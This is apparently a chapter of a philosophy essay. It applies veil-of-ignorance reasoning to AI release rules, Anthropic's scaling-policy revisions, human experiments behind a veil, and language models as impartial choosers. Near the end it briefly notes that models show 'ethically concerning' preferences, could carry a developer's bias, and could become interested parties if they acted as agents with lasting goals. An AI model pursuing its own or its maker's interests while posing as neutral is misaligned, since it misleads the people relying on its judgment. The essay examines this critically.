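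Plain maximin ranks the rules equally, because a future person could end up at 0 under any of them. It also ranks them equally if only living people are parties, because the worst outcome is then 10 under every rule. A catastrophe is ten times as likely under Rule A as under Rule C, but maximin doesn't take probability into account.

A more useful version compares what people can expect under each rule and chooses the rule that is best for the worst-placed person. That is the non-user, who can expect 52.8 under Rule A, 54.6 under Rule B and 49.8 under Rule C. Rule B makes her safer than Rule A does without taking anything from her, while Rule C makes her only slightly safer and leaves her 5 points worse off if all goes well.

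Sterba wanted to secure basic needs and otherwise leave people free. One way to apply this to risk is to choose the least restrictive rule that gives no one more than a set chance of falling below some minimum. If the minimum is 40 and the highest acceptable chance is 1%, Rule A is too dangerous. Rules B and C are both safe enough, so the choice is Rule B, which restricts people less.

### How much depends on the numbers

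The result for living people depends heavily on treating developers as a third of the parties, when in reality they are a tiny fraction of the population. If the parties knew this, as they would behind Hare's veil, they could practically ignore developers and compare users with non-users. They would then choose Rule A only if more than about 46% of living people were users. Here the thinner veil could make the parties more cautious, because they would know how few people get the largest benefits.

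The choice also depends on the assumed risks. If the chance of catastrophe under Rule A were above 8.4%, and everything else stayed the same, the parties would choose Rule B even if they included only living people and developers counted as a third of them. Amodei's 25% is well above that threshold, but a pessimist who used it as the risk under Rule A would also have to believe that testing could reduce the risk to around 1%.

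Rule B's advantage for the worst-placed person holds only if people who don't use AI gain almost nothing from its earlier release, which may well be false. If early release made medicine slightly cheaper and raised non-users from 55 to 57 under Rule A, they could expect about 54.7, a little more than under Rule B.

Sterba's minimum gives Rule B only because Rule B exactly meets the 1% limit. A 0.9% limit would give Rule C, and a 5% limit would give Rule A. Sterba's idea of basic needs doesn't determine what the limit should be.

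Rule C is never the best choice with these numbers, but it comes close. When future people are 90% of the parties, it would beat Rule B if the chance of catastrophe were above about 2.8% under Rule B and still 0.5% under Rule C. People who doubt that testers can find the most dangerous abilities have a reason to prefer Rule C.

Two results depend less on the exact figures. Plain maximin ranks all the rules equally whenever they share the same worst possible outcome. If future people vastly outnumber the living and never being born counts as a loss, the parties will prefer Rule B to Rule A as long as Rule B makes a catastrophe less likely and otherwise leaves later generations almost no worse off.

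### When rivals don't comply

In the example so far, everyone obeys whichever rule the parties choose, an assumption Rawls also made. But Congress can't make a company in Beijing test its models, and a foreign competitor could publish weights as dangerous as any an American company is holding back. Rule B would then place its full burden on the people it covers while preventing only some of the danger.

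If future people make up 90% of the parties, Rule A has an expected value of 80.0. If the chance of catastrophe under Rule B is *p*, Rule B's expected value is 83.7 – 82.7*p*, which falls below 80.0 when *p* is above about 4.4%. Rule B was supposed to reduce the risk from 5% to 1%, so rivals would have to undo about 86% of that reduction before Rule A became the better choice.

Rule B needs a lower risk to beat Rule A when future people make up a smaller share of the parties. If they make up half, Rule B loses to Rule A once its risk is above about 1.8%. Rule C is also less robust than Rule B because it imposes a greater burden. Even if future people make up 90% of the parties, Rule C loses to Rule A once its risk is above about 2.2%.

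A voluntary restriction has the same difficulty to a greater degree, because it binds only one company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this general commitment to pause.

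Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

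Anthropic also gave other reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold in its policy, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the best state hackers.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of the original idea was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards by making further training depend on them.

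The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards and promises regular reports on risk. It also keeps a commitment to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If every developer waited for strong evidence about the others, perhaps none would ever have to delay.

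The critics disagree about what was wrong with the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because the policy had, since its second version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not have followed. But they worried that the change made a dangerous release more likely and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

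A harsher criticism came in November 2026, before Anthropic's public share offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Nate Soares. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed.

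In the invented example, suppose five developers contribute equally to the difference between a 5% risk and a 1% risk. If only one of them follows Rule B, the risk falls by 0.8 points to 4.2%. If future people make up 90% of the parties, that is still just low enough to make following the rule worthwhile, even if we assume that one company's compliance sacrifices as much as everyone's would. Anthropic therefore has to show that pausing would make its rivals more dangerous or lose safety research that nobody else would do, not just that its rivals will go ahead. That may be true, but Anthropic also profits from believing it, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence.

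Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against restricting one company. The parties are choosing a rule for all developers, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that third parties govern every relevant developer and that countries harmonise their standards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* instead accuses Anthropic of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can ask for too little regulation and still prefer the kind that suits it.

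On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause was voluntary, and it came nine months after the company said it could not promise to hold back. But a rival deciding whether to wait too would want to know how long the pause will last, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

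## Running the procedure with real people and stand-ins

The parties who chose between Rules A, B and C were imaginary, and so were the numbers they used. Since the 1980s, researchers have put real people into something like the original position, mostly asking them to divide money. None of the experiments below asked anyone to choose a rule for releasing AI, but they do show whether people can agree unanimously behind a veil and whether they still accept the agreement once they know their own positions.

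### Students who chose a guaranteed floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report on groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed four principles for distributing income, and could add others:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is how the experimenters put Rawls's view.
- Make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi would.
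- Make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum, or "floor".
- Make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the basic version, the students studied the principles, took a test on them and made practice choices for small sums. They then talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed on a principle, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted it and gave each student a random place in that distribution. If they didn't, the experimenters picked the distribution at random too, so the default favoured nobody.

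Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters had accidentally cut the discussion short. Including a few groups that decided by majority, 81 groups chose a principle. About 78% of them chose the guaranteed floor, ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose Rawls's principle.

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey had found the same preference in an earlier paper, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). They describe the floor as what Rawls called an "intuitionistic" principle, because it is meant to balance the position of the worst-off against everyone else's expected gains.

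The floor is close to Sterba's minimum, which covers basic needs and leaves the rest to voluntary agreement. Each group set its own figure, and the averages at the three North American universities were between $10,269 and $11,272 a year, just above the $10,000 the experimenters treated as the poverty level. A student said of a $10,000 floor, "You're not going to be eating caviar on that either." Many students also worried, much as Sterba did about his Free-Riders, that a high floor would discourage people from working.

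The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Their figures ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, and students' attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation. The experiment led people to agree on a kind of rule, but their existing opinions still affected the number in it. For AI, that number can determine which rule people choose. In the invented example, a slightly stricter limit on risk changed Sterba's choice from Rule B to Rule C.

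A defender of Rawls could object that the students were choosing a rule for an afternoon's earnings, whereas his parties choose permanently. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested versions with higher stakes, with payments framed as losses, and with every mention of justice removed. None of these changes significantly affected the floors, but each comparison involved only a handful of groups. The most anyone stood to lose was a $40 credit, which is far less serious than losing a hospital.

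The transcripts also show how much a group's choice can depend on its members. One group chose the highest average after a student argued as "some kind of god" looking down on society. Another member said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

### Living with the agreement

In 28 of the sessions, the students had to work under their principle. They corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to the floor. After three rounds, both those who paid and those who received still strongly supported the floor.

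In ten of these sessions the experimenters imposed the floor without any discussion. Students in those sessions continued to support it too, but students who had chosen the principle themselves were more satisfied with it and more confident in it. Low earners who had taken part in the choice also became much more productive, which reduced the transfers they needed. There was no such gain when the experimenters imposed the rule.

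Discussion also changed people's minds. Across the groups that made a choice, the number of students who ranked the floor first rose from 236 to 287 out of 409. Among students who had the rule imposed on them, it stayed at 25 out of 50. If Congress only imagined what people would agree to, it might reach the same rule but would lose whatever support comes from letting people argue about it.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

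*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the veil to AI in five online studies with 2,508 people in Britain. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game, apparently with three other people, in fields of very unequal quality. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the players with the worst fields or harvest as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

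The researchers report odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who made it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means the choice was more common behind the veil. For example, if half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | Design | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping one's choice |
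|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | No clear effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The two large studies best indicate the size of the effect. Study 1's estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

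For the last column, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random after the game and asked which principle they would choose now. The ratios cover people whose earlier choice was now against their own interest. In Study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%.

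So people were more likely to stick with a choice to help the worst-off if they had made it behind the veil, but about a third of those people still gave it up. The second question was also hypothetical, so sticking with the choice required no sacrifice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had at least paid the tax before they said they still supported it.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. Among people behind the veil in Study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variability in choices, while attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This suggests that the veil does more than make people cautious on their own behalf. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, though, and someone who has just voted to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" is likely to mention fairness. But people behind the veil also mentioned fairness more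 often in Study 5, where no such label prompted them.

The studies can't show that people prefer Rawls's principle to a guaranteed floor, because they offered only two options and neither was a floor. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered all the options, hardly anyone wanted Rawls's principle. A poll that listed only Rule A and Rule C would likewise reveal little about support for Rule B. Each participant also decided alone, so the studies can't show whether people could agree unanimously on AI.

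### Someone to speak for later generations

Japanese researchers have tested something similar to the philosophers' idea of trustees for the unborn. Their version came up at a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012, according to the Future Design Research Center. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo had just presented a mechanism for solving social dilemmas, and someone pointed out that it left out future people. Saijo suggested appointing an imaginary future generation to negotiate with the present one.

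In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo and colleagues tested whether a stand-in for future generations changes what a group chooses. They put people into groups of three, with each group standing for one generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one that was better for the groups after it, as *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* describes. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member spoke for future generations.

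Changing one person's role produced a large shift, but 40% of groups still took the selfish option with a representative of the future present. The percentages also don't show whether the representatives persuaded the other two members or just embarrassed them.

Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used no representative. Participants decided one at a time, as successive generations. Each could take a payoff of X and impose an irreversible cost of D on later people, or accept X – D and impose none. Before deciding, participants had to take the next generation's place and say what they would want the present one to do, which resembles Rawls's later condition on savings. As the title indicates, this exercise made people choose more sustainably.

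But people don't speak equally well for everyone's descendants. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two versions of the game, one with 1,393 people in arbitrary groups and one with 1,781 people that contrasted Japan and China. In both, participants chose more sustainably when future beneficiaries belonged to their own group and more selfishly when those beneficiaries were outsiders. A trustee in Washington who speaks for "future people" may therefore think mostly of future Americans, unless someone also speaks for people who will be born in Lagos.

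### Offices that represent the unborn

A 2015 law created the post of Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The commissioner advises public bodies such as councils and health boards, reviews how they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

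The law covers public bodies in Wales, not AI developers. If Ben's hospital were Welsh, the commissioner could advise it to keep training radiologists while a model reads its scans. But the commissioner has no part in deciding whether a company releases the model.

The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, adopted in September 2024, covers the whole world but has even less force. It commits governments to take later people's interests into account, but it isn't legally binding and lets nobody object on a future person's behalf. Governments put their main promises on AI in a companion text, the Global Digital Compact. Those promises led the UN to set up a scientific panel and a regular international dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can delay the release of an AI model.

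Both are better than no representation, and advice can matter when a government has to answer it in public. But a representative in the Japanese experiment was one of three people making the decision, whereas the Welsh commissioner can only advise decision-makers.

### Language models as parties

Real people can't forget who they are, so perhaps a machine with no social position could choose for them. Neuman (2026) explores this idea in *Justice After Identity*. Rawls tried to reach impartiality by removing people's identities. A language model has no class, nationality or childhood of its own, but it learns from text by and about many different people, so Neuman thinks it might offer a "view from everywhere".

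The abstract refers to data comparing the moral judgments of people, of base models and of models with further training. (A base model has learned only to predict text.) The draft contains no such results, so for now *Justice After Identity* is a proposal for research. Its main tests are these:

- Put the same question to a model with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, then as someone who doesn't know which position she will have.
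- Use invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model can't rely on what it has learned about real groups.
- Describe a society in which the group that used to dominate is now the poorest, and see whether the model helps those who are worst off now.
- Compare base models with finished ones, to find out whether any impartiality comes from the original text or from the company's later training.

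These would be good tests of whether a model ignores irrelevant labels. Passing them wouldn't settle what the parties should choose, because Rawls and Harsanyi both ignore such labels and still disagree about risk.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the guaranteed floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups in their baseline. The match is less impressive because the original experiment is famous, so accounts of it were probably in the models' training data.

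The match also depended on the set-up. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose Rawls's principle, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the researchers described the agents' roles in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Whoever picks the model and the language can therefore influence the result.

Letting models deliberate may shift the result again. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models differed in how willing they were, on their own, to endorse harming someone for the greater good, and that they became more willing in groups. A panel of models might therefore move towards Harsanyi's answer simply because its members had talked.

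By contrast, models mostly agree on textbook cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that all eight, when pressed, approved of a man stealing a drug to save his wife, a case much like Sterba's example of Tina and the cancer cure. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not independent and their unanimity adds little evidence.

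Models also don't reliably predict what people would do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve of them in standard economic games. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, only one model matched the average human offer of 40%. None matched how much people give when the other player has no say. A model's consent is therefore poor evidence that the public would consent. These results don't disqualify a model as an impartial chooser, though, since Rawls's parties aren't supposed to behave like ordinary people either.

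Neuman acknowledges that commercial development shapes what models produce. Suppose Congress asked Anthropic's model Claude to choose between Rules A, B and C. Anthropic would earn less under Rule C, and it decides how to train Claude. It could bias Claude's answer without meaning to, because its staff might sincerely believe that careful release does more good than harm, and reward answers that sound sensible to them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found consistent preferences in language models, some of them "ethically concerning", so having no social position doesn't make a model neutral.

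Congress could put the same question to models from several companies and publish the prompts. That might expose a bias towards one company, but not a bias that all developers share, such as a belief that releases usually turn out well. So a model from an interested company shouldn't count as a neutral party, even alongside its competitors' models.

Models could still be useful as advisers, for instance by identifying people nobody has considered, such as patients in care homes. Neuman likewise wants models only to advise, and wants affected people to be able to correct the models' descriptions of them. He calls simulated representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". He also warns that a model acting as an agent with lasting goals could become an interested party.

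### Whether uncertainty about AI is already a veil

Perhaps AI has made everyone's future so uncertain that nobody needs to imagine a veil. A well-paid programmer can't be sure that her skills will be worth anything in ten years, and a rich country can't be sure of staying rich. The more AI might change, the less people can predict their future position from their present one, and the more reason they have to want rules that are tolerable for everybody.

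*Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants?* makes a similar argument about the distant future. If you care about your descendants in 200 or 2,000 years and know almost nothing about who they will be, you have reason to want a society that is fair to whoever lives in it. The post also describes a proposal on rules for outer space by Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews of the RAND Corporation. Nobody yet knows which country will have to clean up space debris or will profit first from mining, so they recommend agreeing on binding rules while countries are still behind this veil of ignorance.

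This is hard to apply to AI releases because the people with the most influence know their positions quite well. Amara doesn't know what 2060 will be like, but she knows that she owns shares in a developer and that Rule C would lower their value this year. Moonshot knows that it publishes weights, and the US government knows that several leading developers are American. They can all use this knowledge to bargain, as Matthew the trumpeter did.

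Rawls's veil also hides the same facts from everyone, whereas in practice some people know more than others. A developer that has tested an unreleased model knows more about what is coming than Ben does, so it can support rules that look neutral but benefit it. Concern for distant descendants doesn't remove this advantage, especially if people favour their own group's descendants.

Real uncertainty is more useful for questions where nobody yet knows who will win or lose. For example, developers don't know whose model will cause the first major accident, so they might agree now on a fund to compensate the victims. After an accident, the companies whose models didn't cause it would have much less reason to pay.

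### Signs that a run has failed

Anyone who tries the procedure on a real AI rule, with people or with stand-ins, should look for these signs of failure:

- The developer drew up the list of parties. If it invited only its customers, nobody spoke for the hospitals that an attacker might target.
- Nobody told the parties what would happen if they disagreed. If the company was going to release the model anyway, those who wanted to wait had nothing to bargain with.
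- A stand-in for children, foreigners or future people could speak, but the others could ignore the objection without giving a reason.
- The result changed when someone reworded the options, left one out or used a different language model.
- The agreement collapsed once people knew their positions. One shareholder who changes her mind proves little, but if most of the participants do, the organisers can't claim that people still accept the rule.
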